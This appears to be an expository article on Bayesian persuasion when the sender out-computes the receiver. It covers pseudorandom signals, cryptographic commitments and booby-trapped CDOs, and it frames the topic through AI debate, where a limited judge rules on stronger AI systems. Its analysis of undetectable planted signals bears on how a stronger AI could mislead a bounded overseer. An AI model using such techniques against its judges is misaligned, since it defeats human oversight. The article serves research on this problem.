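# Persuasion when the sender can compute more than the receiver

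## Background on persuasion and limited computation

In economics and computer science, persuasion means changing what someone does by choosing what information reaches her, rather than by paying her or narrowing her options. A lobbyist does this by deciding which studies to fund, and a software maker does it by deciding what a free trial will include. The party who chooses the information is the sender, and the party who acts on it is the receiver. Economists have mostly studied receivers who can work out everything that follows from what they see, which no real receiver can do. Some conclusions follow logically from data a person already has, but no known method would let her reach them in a useful amount of time. A sender may be able to exploit this limitation. That possibility matters for AI safety because, in a proposal called debate, a judge with limited computing power rules on arguments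 by much stronger AI systems.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which introduces it with a courtroom example. A defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the prosecutor and judge both know this prior. The judge gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) The prosecutor gets a utility of 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation, choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but he cannot lie or suppress a result.

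If the prosecutor orders no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. He can do better with an investigation that has two possible outcomes, g and i. Every guilty defendant produces g. An innocent defendant produces i with probability 4/7 and g with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones produce g. When the judge sees g, her posterior, the probability of guilt she assigns after the evidence, is therefore 0.5, and she convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

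It is tempting to call this deception, but the judge's beliefs are accurate throughout. She holds a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 and a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior. In general, if a signal leads to posterior μ with probability τ(μ), and μ₀ is the prior, then

Σ τ(μ) · μ = μ₀.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of posteriors Bayes plausible if it averages to the prior. They prove that this is the only restriction on the sender, since for any such spread there is a signal that produces it. So a sender can raise the receiver's belief in some cases only by lowering it in others, and a receiver who updates correctly is never misled on average. Half of the defendants to whom the judge gives even odds of guilt are guilty. She convicts 30 innocent people, as she expected. Without any evidence she would also have made 30 mistakes,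 by acquitting the 30 guilty. The investigation therefore changes who bears her errors but not how many she makes, and all the gain goes to the prosecutor.

The result requires the receiver to know the signalling rule, which gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world. The sender must fix this rule openly before he learns the state and then follow it, which economists call commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases such as clinical trials, which researchers must register before they enrol a patient. Dughmi's survey, *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, adds that an automated sender could publish the source code of its signalling scheme for receivers to audit. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) weakens the assumption by having the receiver estimate the rule from experience and respond rationally to her estimate.

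### The assumption that she can compute her posterior

The model assumes that a receiver who knows the rule can also compute her posterior. In the courtroom example, this takes one line of arithmetic. It may be much harder when the sender publishes source code, because to apply Bayes's rule the receiver must work out how probable the program makes the observed signal in every possible state of the world. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of actions open to the receiver. They study how this affects the sender and show that, in one natural case, even calculating his best achievable payoff is intractable under standard assumptions. They still assume that the receiver performs the Bayesian update.

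Models of imperfect receivers often assume that the receiver computes her posterior exactly but chooses her action imperfectly. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022), her choices range from random to perfect as a parameter β goes from zero to infinity. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, let her take any action that is nearly optimal given her posterior.

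*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) addresses the step that these models skip. Its hardness results imply that, for any feasible procedure for choosing based on signals, some experiment has outcomes that are too hard for the procedure to interpret. This is a worst-case result, so it shows that such signals exist but not that they are common. Most of the threat depends on when a sender could efficiently produce them, which the paper leaves open.

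If the receiver cannot compute the posterior, the averaging condition still holds for the beliefs an ideal reasoner would form, but it no longer constrains hers. She might ignore the signal and act on her prior, which leaves her uninformed but not misled. She might be misled by taking a rigged signal for an honest one, and end up with a belief that is wrong in a direction the sender could predict. Or she might foresee the manipulation without being able to spot it in any given case, and discount whatever such senders tell her. That protects her, but she also stops believing honest senders. The formal models differ a good deal in which of these outcomes they establish.

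### Polynomial time and the classes built on it

Theorists make "cannot compute" precise by asking how running time grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on an input of length n, it takes at most about nᵏ steps for some fixed k. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes roughly n² single-digit products, so doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the work. Trying every n-digit combination on a lock takes 10ⁿ attempts, so adding one digit multiplies the work by ten. Theorists usually treat polynomial time as feasible, though the standard is generous because it also includes algorithms that take n¹⁰⁰ steps.

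The class P contains the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Deciding whether one whole number divides another is in P, because long division settles it. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* explains. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is trivial for a computer. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

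PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on an n × n board. A program can play out one line of moves at a time and erase it before starting the next, so it only needs room for one line, even though the number of lines is enormous. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. PSPACE matters here because, in theory, both interactive proofs and debate let a polynomial-time judge settle PSPACE questions with help from parties that have more computing power.

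*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates a definition from cryptography, in which a probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every constant c as the length k of the secret grows. For example, the chance of guessing a random k-bit password in one try is 2⁻ᵏ, which is negligible. At k = 100 it is about one in 10³⁰, while 1/k³ is one in a million. The definition suits polynomial-time receivers because they can make only a polynomial number of tries, and if each try has a negligible chance of success, the chance that any of them succeeds is also negligible.

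Two distributions X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test D satisfies

| Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1] | < negl(k),

where negl(k) stands for a negligible function. In words, no feasible test gives the answer "yes" noticeably more often on samples from one than on samples from the other. Take two long reports of equal length, one concluding that a defendant is guilty and the other that he is innocent, and encrypt each with a short secret key. If the cipher is secure, no feasible test of the scrambled text does noticeably better than a coin toss at telling which report is which. An unbounded reader, one with no limit on computing time, would try every key until readable text appeared. The two distributions may differ completely, then, and still be the same for all practical purposes to someone without the key. Finzi and colleagues conclude that information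 depends on the observer: the same data can be structured for one and random for another. The output of a pseudorandom generator is their main example.

### Private information made by arithmetic

Economists usually think of private information as a fact that one party has seen and the other has not. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) uses multiplication to show that computation alone can produce it. Anyone can multiply 7019 by 5683 and get 39888977, but a person who looks for the factors of 39888977 by trying the primes in order must test hundreds of them before reaching 5683. Multiplying two 500-digit primes to get a thousand-digit number takes some 250,000 single-digit products, which a phone does at once, while factoring the result by trying the primes in order would take around 10⁴⁹⁷ divisions. Much faster methods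 exist, but the time they need still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. Whoever made the number therefore knows its factors, while others who can read the number have no feasible way to find them.

Factoring records show roughly what is feasible. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring a 270-digit challenge number in September 2026 with the AI model Claude. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes progress against keys of about 309 digits and notes that 2048-bit keys, about 617 digits, remain secure. A large quantum computer would make factoring much easier, but Arora and colleagues set that possibility aside because it does not seem to affect the other hard problems their results about finance depend on.

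Suppose the prosecutor in the courtroom example publishes a rule for his report. He will pick two random 500-digit primes, with the smaller one ending in 1 or 3 if the defendant is guilty and in 7 or 9 if innocent, and report only their product. A judge who could factor the product would always learn the truth. Her posteriors would be 0 and 1, averaging to the prior of 0.3, as they must. A real judge cannot factor it, so she learns nothing she can use, stays at 0.3 and acquits. Although the product reveals the truth to anyone who can factor it, it neither informs nor misleads her, and the prosecutor gains nothing by reporting it.

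A sender profits only if the receiver acts on a number that he understands and she does not. Arora and colleagues imagine a financial contract that contains a thousand-digit integer and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, equals the last digit of one of the integer's factors. An unsophisticated seller can write this contract and estimate its value fairly well, but even the most sophisticated bank could not price it. Nobody trades such a contract, and a sensible buyer would refuse it because the difficulty is obvious, so a dangerous version would have to look like an ordinary product.

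### Private facts, planted secrets and search

A sender can know more than the receiver in several ways, which call for different remedies. In the classical case, he holds private facts, such as which of his loans are bad. This advantage does not depend on computing power, because a receiver with unlimited computing power would lack the facts too. Requiring the sender to disclose them would solve the problem.

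The sender may instead hold a planted secret, a pattern that he built into the data when he made it. The receiver already has all the data, and an unbounded receiver would find the pattern unaided. The sender needs no more computing power than she has. In the factoring example, he needs only coin flips, pen and paper, because his whole advantage comes from having multiplied the primes himself instead of having to factor their product. Planted secrets can also be combined with private facts. In Arora and colleagues' main model, a seller knows which assets are bad and conceals them in a pattern of this kind.

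Finally, the sender may have more computation for search. Both parties look at the same data, which nobody has tampered with, but he can explore more of it than the receiver can. This can benefit her when she can check what he finds. If he finds 300 mutual friends, for example, she can check his answer in 44,850 look-ups. His advantage becomes dangerous when she has no comparable check. She has no short list to inspect if he claims that no such group exists, or that the evidence he shows her is typical of the evidence he found. A faster computer would help her narrow his lead in search, but even a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps her against a well-made planted secret, because he can offset it by adding a few digits.

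### Hardness is an assumption

All of this rests on problems that people believe are hard but have not proved to be. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find any secret that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, including planted factors. Most researchers think that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in December 2026, according to the Quanta Magazine item *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (3 December). The item reports that AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved a simpler algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which many experts regarded as a step towards proving it. Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity the same day, is confident that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to a proof.

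Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough for a sender who plants secrets. It would mean that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of certain problems, but the sender needs the instances he can generate to be hard nearly every time. Factoring, for example, might be easy even if P ≠ NP. Theorems about planted secrets therefore assume that a particular problem is hard, and the choice of problem matters.

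Such assumptions sometimes fail. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, and bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that RSA-2048, the factoring-based standard used in online finance, was not broken either. The companies are withholding their methods. Until such a method becomes public, a problem can be easy for the few who know it and infeasible for everyone else, and a receiver cannot tell from the problem itself that this has happened.

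## Signals that a limited receiver cannot tell from random ones

A buyer can refuse a contract that contains a thousand-digit number, because she can see that she cannot price it. She has less warning when a planted secret looks like ordinary noise. Cryptographers make such noise with a pseudorandom generator. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, defines this as a fixed polynomial-time algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one, with outputs computationally indistinguishable from truly random strings of the same length.

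The definition covers every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented yet. Goldreich warns that the random-number generators in typical software do not meet this standard. At best, their makers have shown that the generators pass certain statistical tests, which does not guarantee that they will pass others. A test may also run longer than the generator, for example for the cube of the generator's running time, so the sender does not need a faster computer than the receiver.

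Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Levin observes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that a generator's output cannot be random in the classical sense, but that testing this takes an unrealistic amount of time, for example to search through every possible seed.

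### A string that is random only if the news is good

The following example is illustrative, not a result from the literature. An asset is good or bad with equal odds, and the sender knows which. He must publish a string of 2k bits. If the asset is good, he tosses a coin 2k times and publishes the results. If it is bad, he tosses the coin only k times, uses the results as a seed for the pseudorandom generator G, and publishes its 2k-bit output. The receiver knows this rule and has her own copy of G.

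If she were unbounded, she would run G on all 2ᵏ seeds and look for the published string. There are 2²ᵏ strings of that length and G can produce at most 2ᵏ of them, so a truly random string is on her list with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. If no seed produces the string, the asset is certainly good. If m seeds produce it, Bayes's rule gives

Pr(good | string) = 2⁻²ᵏ / (2⁻²ᵏ + m · 2⁻ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + m · 2ᵏ).

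With k = 3, the receiver could check all eight seeds by hand. If exactly one of them produces the string she sees, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the asset is good. With k = 128, that chance falls below 1 in 10³⁸, so an unbounded receiver is almost certain of the state whatever she sees. But there are then about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe.

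A polynomial-time receiver has to use some quicker test D, which outputs 1 when she should call the asset bad. She is right with probability

½ + ½ ( Pr[D = 1 | bad] − Pr[D = 1 | good] ),

and the difference in brackets is negligible by the definition of G. She might as well toss a coin. If she quotes a probability instead, and someone scores her by the square of her error, no efficient procedure does noticeably better than quoting 0.5 every time. In that sense she stays at one half. Records of past strings would not help her, even with a label on each to show whether the asset turned out good or bad. She can already make as many labelled strings as she likes, by tossing coins and running G herself.

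Finzi and colleagues split the shortest description of the data that an observer can use within her time limit into two parts, epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the number of bits that describe structure, and time-bounded entropy is the number that remain unpredictable to her. When the asset is bad and k = 128, an unbounded observer needs only the program G and its seed of 128 unpredictable bits, while a polynomial-time observer needs about 256 unpredictable bits, as many as for real coin tosses.

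The sender can later prove that the asset was bad by revealing the seed, which anyone can check by running G once. He has no comparably short proof that the asset was good, because he would have to rule out every seed.

### Full disclosure that reveals nothing

Regulators often require a sender to disclose his private information. He can comply and still tell a limited receiver nothing by using a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope. In the version that Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) define in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, the sender runs an algorithm on the bit he wants to record and some random bits. The algorithm produces a commitment string, which he publishes, and a key, which he keeps. No efficient test distinguishes commitments to 0 from commitments to 1, but each commitment permanently fixes one bit, and only one key opens it. Cryptographers usually assume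 that such schemes exist.

Suppose the prosecutor in the courtroom example learns whether each defendant is guilty, and a new law requires him to publish a report from which the answer can be deduced. He reports g or i by the same rule as before and attaches a cryptographic commitment to the truth. A computationally unbounded judge would ignore the g or i, break the commitment by brute force and convict only the 30 guilty defendants. A polynomial-time judge can learn nothing from the commitment, so she convicts all 60 defendants reported as g, as she did before the law.

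The same trick works with any signal. A sender can take any rule he would like to use and attach a commitment to the state. The resulting rule is fully revealing, but a limited receiver responds to it as she would to the original. The judge is no worse off than in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, and her beliefs are still accurate, but she doesn't get the benefit that the law was meant to give her. To provide it, the law would have to require disclosure in a form she can read, which here means making the sender hand over the key.

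A sender can also publish a commitment that informs only the readers who already know the key. Halpern and colleagues describe a game in which two players win only if they choose the same bit. The first player commits to a random bit using a key that the second player already knows, so she reads the commitment and always matches him.

### When an undetectable difference can cost her something

Suppose the receiver cannot tell apart two signal distributions X and Y, perhaps an honest one and a rigged one. If she follows an efficient strategy and could efficiently compute her payoff v(s), a number between 0 and 1, from the signal s, then her expected payoff is nearly the same under both distributions.

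To prove this, turn her payoff into a test. Given a signal s, the test computes v(s) and then outputs 1 with probability v(s). It outputs 1 on signals from X with probability E[v(X)], her average payoff under X, and on signals from Y with probability E[v(Y)]. It therefore tells the distributions apart with an advantage of

| E[v(X)] − E[v(Y)] |.

The test runs in polynomial time, so this quantity is negligible if X and Y are computationally indistinguishable. If the payoffs differed noticeably, she could use the difference to detect the rigging.

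Goldreich proves a related result for programs that use random bits. If those bits are replaced with a pseudorandom generator's output, no efficient search will find inputs on which an efficient observer could notice the change. So a receiver who only wants the published string to supply random bits for a traffic simulation, for example, loses nothing when the string is pseudorandom.

The sender can therefore harm the receiver only if her payoff depends on something she cannot compute from what she sees. In the asset example, her payoff depends on whether the asset is good, which she cannot compute from the string. Tampered derivatives can cost their buyers money in the same way, because the buyers cannot compute from what they see whether a loan will eventually default. Once enough assets have paid out or failed, the receiver can compare the results with what she expected and conclude that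 the sender is not following the rule she thought he was, but she still cannot pick out the next bad asset.

The argument also needs a limit on the size of the payoffs. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, consider two gambles that both pay 0 except with a negligible probability ε, when the first pays 1 and the second −1. The gambles are indistinguishable, and their averages differ by only 2ε. But if the payoffs are ±2ᵏ and ε is 2⁻ᵏ, the first gamble is worth +1 on average and the second −1, and no feasible number of trials would reveal the difference. The argument therefore does not rule out rare, enormous losses, even when the receiver could compute every payoff.

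### Misled, uninformed or discounting

Suppose half of the assets are worth 100, the rest are worth nothing, and the price is 70. A buyer who knows the sender's rule but cannot apply it values every asset at 50 and buys none. An unbounded buyer would buy only the good ones and make 30 on half of the offers, or 15 per offer on average. The limited buyer misses that gain because she is uninformed, though she holds no false belief.

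The buyer might instead believe that the sender follows a simpler, honest rule, publishing a random string if the asset is good and nothing if it is bad, when in fact he is using the generator as before. Every string looks random to her, so she takes every asset to be good and buys them all. She expects to make 30 on each but loses 20 on average. She is misled because she is wrong about the rule, and a sender who tossed coins in both states would fool her just as well. The generator does give the sender a defence, since his strings reveal the state in principle, as a disclosure law might demand. It also lets him help a friend identify the bad assets by passing on the seeds.

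A more suspicious buyer might think that half of all senders are honest and half use the generator. If she is right, then of 100 senders, 50 have good assets and publish strings, and 25 have bad assets but also publish strings. The other 25 have bad assets and admit it by publishing nothing. Two-thirds of the strings therefore come from senders with good assets, so she will pay up to about 67 and refuses the price of 70. Her estimate is correct on average, and the dishonest senders get nothing from her. But the 25 honest senders with good assets cannot sell either, although each holds something worth 100. At a price of 60 she would buy from all 75, knowing that a third of her purchases are worthless.

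The same unreadable string leads to all these results, so proving that a signal is indistinguishable from a random one does not by itself show that anyone has been deceived. Whether the receiver is deceived also depends on what the receiver believes about the sender.

### Games with players who cannot decrypt

Game theorists describe what a player knows by sorting the possible histories of a game into information sets. She cannot tell apart the histories in one set, so she must act the same way after all of them. Cryptographic commitments do not fit this scheme. A commitment to 0 and a commitment to 1 are different strings, so they fall in different information sets, and the player who receives one formally knows which bit it hides, even if she cannot compute it.

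Halpern and colleagues use a small game to work out how to handle this. Player 1 puts one of two choices in an envelope, and player 2 then makes her own choice. Player 1 can open the envelope or destroy it. He wins 1 from her if he opens it and the choices differ, and otherwise he loses 1 to her. With a real envelope, both do best to choose at random, and each breaks even on average. If player 1 uses a cryptographic commitment instead, an unbounded player 2 can read it and win every time. A polynomial-time player 2 can't read it, so her game is effectively the same as with the envelope.

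The formal argument replaces the single game with a sequence of games in which the commitment strings get longer, and maps every history in the sequence to a history of the envelope game. Under certain conditions on the mapping, an efficient player cannot distinguish histories that belong to the same information set in the envelope game. If she could, she would act differently after each and produce a pattern of play that no strategy in the envelope game can produce. An information set can therefore represent facts a player has not seen or facts she has seen but cannot decode. An analyst can treat the buyer in the asset example as if she had received a sealed envelope.

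In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, adapt this to players with limited computing power by requiring strategies to run in polynomial time and having players ignore negligible gains. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) explains that the time limit is needed because cryptographic protocols lose their meaning if players can compute without bound. Players must ignore negligible gains because there may otherwise be no best strategy, since a player can always spend a little longer trying to decrypt. Halpern and colleagues also prove that every Nash equilibrium of the envelope game, or of any finite game their method covers, has a computational counterpart. The proof again turns a payoff gap into a distinguishing test. The converse is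 false because players who share a key can coordinate in ways that envelopes do not allow.

In these equilibria, each player responds correctly to the strategies the others actually use. The models can therefore represent receivers who are uninformed or who discount what they are told, but not receivers who mistake a dishonest rule for an honest one.

Players can even benefit from being unable to read a message. Dodis and colleagues use the game of Chicken, in which each player either dares or backs down. If both back down, they get 4 each. If only one dares, he gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they get nothing. The best fair outcome they can reach by choosing at random among the Nash equilibria is worth 3 each. A trusted mediator could pick, with equal odds, one of the three outcomes in which at least one player backs down, and tell each player only his own move. Both would then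 do best to obey, and each would average 3⅓. Dodis and colleagues show that polynomial-time players can replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol, whereas two players with unlimited computing power cannot in general replace him just by talking.

In *Cryptographically Blinded Games*, Hubáček and Park extend this to outcomes in which players must commit to following the mediator's advice before they see it. Ordinarily that takes a binding contract, since a player who reads the advice may prefer to ignore it. In their protocol, players receive encrypted actions and play them without reading them, so they learn nothing that would change their minds. However, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that for some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats, meaning punishments that a player would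 not want to carry out.

The allowance for negligible gains breaks down when payoffs can be exponentially large, so Psomas and colleagues propose a different definition of equilibrium. They compare the average payoff from many plays of the prescribed strategy with the average from equally many plays of an alternative. The strategies form a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if no alternative comes out ahead noticeably more often than it falls behind. Over a polynomial number of plays, events of negligible probability almost never occur, so they rarely affect the comparison, however large their payoffs. Psomas and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium with ideal, unbreakable cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when a real protocol replaces the ideal cryptography, as long as the protocol's security does not depend on the players behaving well. In an ordinary fixed game with bounded payoffs,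 the new definition coincides with Nash's. It is more general because it disregards the rare, enormous losses that a limit on payoffs would rule out, so a receiver who cares about her expected loss would still have to count them separately.

### Hiding the signal from the sender

So far the sender has hidden things from the receiver. Hiding can also help the receiver by making the sender's commitment to his announced rule credible. Some rules for debate similarly use hiding to protect the honest debater.

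The prosecutor in the courtroom example has a reason to break his commitment. The rule gives some innocent defendants a g and the rest an i. Suppose he sees each result before the judge does, and can secretly discard an i and draw again. Every g he reports is still a genuine draw, and he could attach a proof that he generated it correctly. But if he keeps redrawing, all 70 innocent defendants eventually get a g. A judge who trusts him convicts all 100 people, believing that half are guilty when only 30 percent are. A judge who foresees the trick learns nothing from g, still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, and acquits everyone. The prosecutor would then get no convictions instead of 60, so he would gain by giving up his ability to interfere.

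Azar (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, a staff report that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in May, studies this problem with bank stress tests as the main application. A regulator may want to disclose results partly at random, so as to discipline weak banks without starting a run. Depositors have to believe that it will not look at the draw and hold back a bad one. Azar's solution is to keep the draw from the sender. In the ideal version, a trusted mediator

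- draws the state from the prior and shows it to the sender,
- draws a signal from the announced rule for that state and gives it to the receiver,
- tells the sender nothing about which signal came up.

A cryptographic protocol replaces the mediator and gives the receiver a certificate that the signal is genuine. Azar uses the payoff argument to show that, when both sides follow the protocol, their average payoffs differ only negligibly from those in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. No protocol can force a sender to take part, so a variant lets him withdraw publicly after he sees the state but before the signal is drawn, which means his decision cannot depend on the draw.

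Azar's main theorem is that this form of persuasion is cryptographically equivalent to secure two-party computation, meaning that each can be used to build the other. Secure two-party computation lets two parties compute a function of their private inputs while each learns only their own output. Persuasion and secure computation are linked by random oblivious transfer, in which the sender gets two random strings and the receiver gets one of them, knowing which one it is, without the sender finding out.

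To prove one direction, let the state be a pair of random strings, and let the signalling rule be to toss a coin to choose one of the strings, then reveal it and whether it is the first or second. Running Azar's mechanism on this rule is random oblivious transfer.

For the other direction, suppose the sender has two messages and the receiver wants one of them without revealing which. He holds strings 0 and 1, and she holds one of the two. She tells him whether the number of the message she wants matches the number of her string. If it does, he scrambles message 0 with string 0 and message 1 with string 1. If not, he swaps the strings. Either way, she can unscramble only the message she wants. Her answer does not reveal her choice, because he does not know which string she holds. By a classical theorem, this kind of transfer is enough to build a secure protocol for any efficient two-party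 computation, including the one Azar's mediator performs.

Hiding the draw is therefore more than a convenience, because anyone who achieves this kind of commitment has also built the tools for secure two-party computation, which depend on computationally hard problems. Standard assumptions about public-key cryptography are enough, and so is the assumed hardness of the lattice problems behind post-quantum schemes. Azar points out that computational limits usually restrict what institutions can achieve, but here they make a credible promise possible.

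The protocol does not establish that the state is true, so in the stress-test application, auditors still have to check the bank's accounts before the draw. Azar's definition protects the draw only from senders who run in polynomial time. A sender who could break the underlying assumption might read the draw before the receiver does and withdraw whenever he disliked it. The receiver could not tell whether he was reacting to the draw or to the state.

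## Hiding bad assets in financial products

A bank that sells its mortgages knows more about them than the buyers do. George Akerlof made this kind of problem famous in 1970 with the example of used cars, some of which are "lemons" that look sound but do not work. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, a lemon is worth nothing, and one car in five is a lemon. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $800. An owner who knows his car works will accept that only if the car is worth at least $200 less to him than to the buyer, perhaps because he needs the cash. Arora and colleagues call this $200 gap the lemon cost. If it is too large, the owners of working cars leave the market.

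Banks can shrink the lemon cost with a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, which pools many loans and divides the income into layers called tranches. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages, each of which has a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1 million. The buyer of the senior tranche gets the first $80 million, and the bank keeps the rest. If defaults are independent, she gets the full $80 million unless more than 20 borrowers default, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the bank secretly knows that the default rate is 15 percent. The whole pool is worth $5 million less than she thinks, but her tranche is worth only about $150,000 less, so the bank's secret hardly matters to her. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that, in a model of this kind, the lemon cost of a single CDO tends to zero as the pool grows.

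Arora and colleagues consider a seller who has too many loans for one CDO, so he must build many CDOs and decide which loans go into each.

### Overloading a few pools

In their model, the seller holds N classes of similar assets, such as loans to New Jersey borrowers with credit scores in a certain range. He builds M products, each from a pool of D assets, all from different classes. An asset in a good class defaults with probability ½, and every asset in a lemon class defaults. Buyers know these probabilities and can see which classes go into which pool, but only the seller knows which classes are lemons. Each product pays a fixed sum unless too many of its assets default, in which case it pays nothing. Arora and colleagues call this a binary CDO and treat it as a simplified senior tranche. The seller keeps any income the products do not pay out.

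With N = 4,000, M = 1,000 and D = 400, each class supplies 100 assets. A pool of 400 good assets averages 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of √D/2, or 10. If the product pays unless more than 230 assets default, it fails about 0.1 percent of the time. If 80 of the 4,000 classes are lemons and the seller spreads their assets evenly, each pool gets 8 lemons, the average number of defaults rises to 204, and about 4 of the 1,000 products fail. If he instead puts 60 lemons into each of 133 pools and almost none into the others, each loaded pool averages 60 + 340/2 = 230 defaults, right at the threshold, so nearly half of those products fail. In all, about 65 products fail instead of 4, although the number of lemons is the same.

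This works because chance moves the number of defaults by only about √D, so a surplus of a few times √D lemons outweighs it. The larger the pool, the smaller the share of lemons the seller needs. To bring the average up to the same three-standard-deviation threshold, he needs 60 lemons in a pool of 400, or 15 percent, and 600 in a pool of 40,000, or 1.5 percent. Arora and colleagues compare this to a close election, which a fairly small bloc of voters can swing. The way he pools the assets does not change their expected income, so whatever the buyers lose goes to him.

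### A dense patch in a random graph

The pools can be drawn as a bipartite graph, with one set of dots for asset classes, another for products, and a line from each product to every class in its pool. If the seller pools his assets at random, the graph is random. If he overloads some pools with lemons, those products have far more lines to the lemon classes than they would by chance. A buyer would have to look for this planted dense subgraph, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap.

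A buyer with unlimited computing power can detect a trap without knowing which classes are lemons. She can go through every possible set of lemon classes, about 10¹⁶⁹ sets if 80 of the 4,000 classes are lemons, and check whether any is over-represented in a large group of products. If none is, there is no trap. An honest seller will almost certainly pass this test, because random pooling almost never creates such a pattern by accident.

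She could catch the crude trap above much faster by counting the classes that each pair of pools shares. Two random pools of 400 share about 40 classes, give or take 6. Two loaded pools share about 75, because each contains 60 of the same 80 lemon classes. A computer can compare all 499,500 pairs in moments. To escape this test, a seller needs more lemon classes and must load proportionally fewer pools.

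A subtler test counts how often two products share two classes, since a trap makes this happen too often. Another uses semidefinite programming, an optimisation method, to put an upper limit on how dense any patch of the graph can be. This exposes traps with many more loaded pools than lemon classes. An algorithm by Bhaskara and colleagues finds patches whose density is high for their size, on a logarithmic scale. Arora and colleagues look for traps that evade all these tests and still make money.

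Their formal assumption compares two ways of building the graph. In the honest one, R, every product gets D random classes. In the rigged one, P, the seller picks 2n lemon classes and m products at random, gives each of those m products d lemon classes, and fills the remaining places at random. The densest subgraph assumption holds that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell R from P with any fixed advantage, provided that for some δ > 0, as the market grows,

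- MD grows faster than N,
- MD²/N grows faster than (md²/n)²,
- n is at least of order N^(0.5+δ), and m at least of order M^(0.5+δ),
- d is at most about √D, up to logarithmic factors.

The condition on (md²/n)² prevents the cycle-counting and semidefinite tests from detecting the loaded pools. When d is about √D, it also limits the seller to roughly n√(M/N) loaded pools.

### What the lemons cost

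In the model, the number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2n, so it averages n. Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost of a set of products F as

E[ F | no lemons ] − min E[ F | 2n lemons ],

where the minimum is over every way the seller could place the lemons. This is what a seller with no lemons gives up if buyers pay him only what the products would be worth in the worst case. Without derivatives the lemon cost is n, because a good class yields ½ on average and 2n of them have turned into lemons that yield nothing.

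The cost of complexity is the extra lemon cost that a polynomial-time buyer cannot rule out. Formally, it is the most by which the average lemon cost of a rigged construction can exceed that of the honest one when she cannot distinguish the two. For binary CDOs, its size follows from the limit on m. The trap ruins about n√(M/N) products, each worth about N/M, so the loss is about n√(N/M).

| Product | Lemon cost if the buyer can rule out tampering | Lemon cost for a polynomial-time buyer |
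|---|---|---|
| No derivatives | n | n |
| Binary CDO | n · N/(M√D) | n · √(N/M) |
| Tranched CDO | n · N/(MD) | n · √(N/(MD)) |
| Binary CDO-squared | tends to 0 | N/4 |
| Tranched CDO-squared | tends to 0 | n · √(N/(MD)) |

The entries leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With N = 4,000, M = 1,000 and D = 400, binary CDOs cut the lemon cost from n to 0.2n for a buyer who can rule out tampering. For a buyer who cannot, they raise it to 2n, so she would be better off without derivatives.

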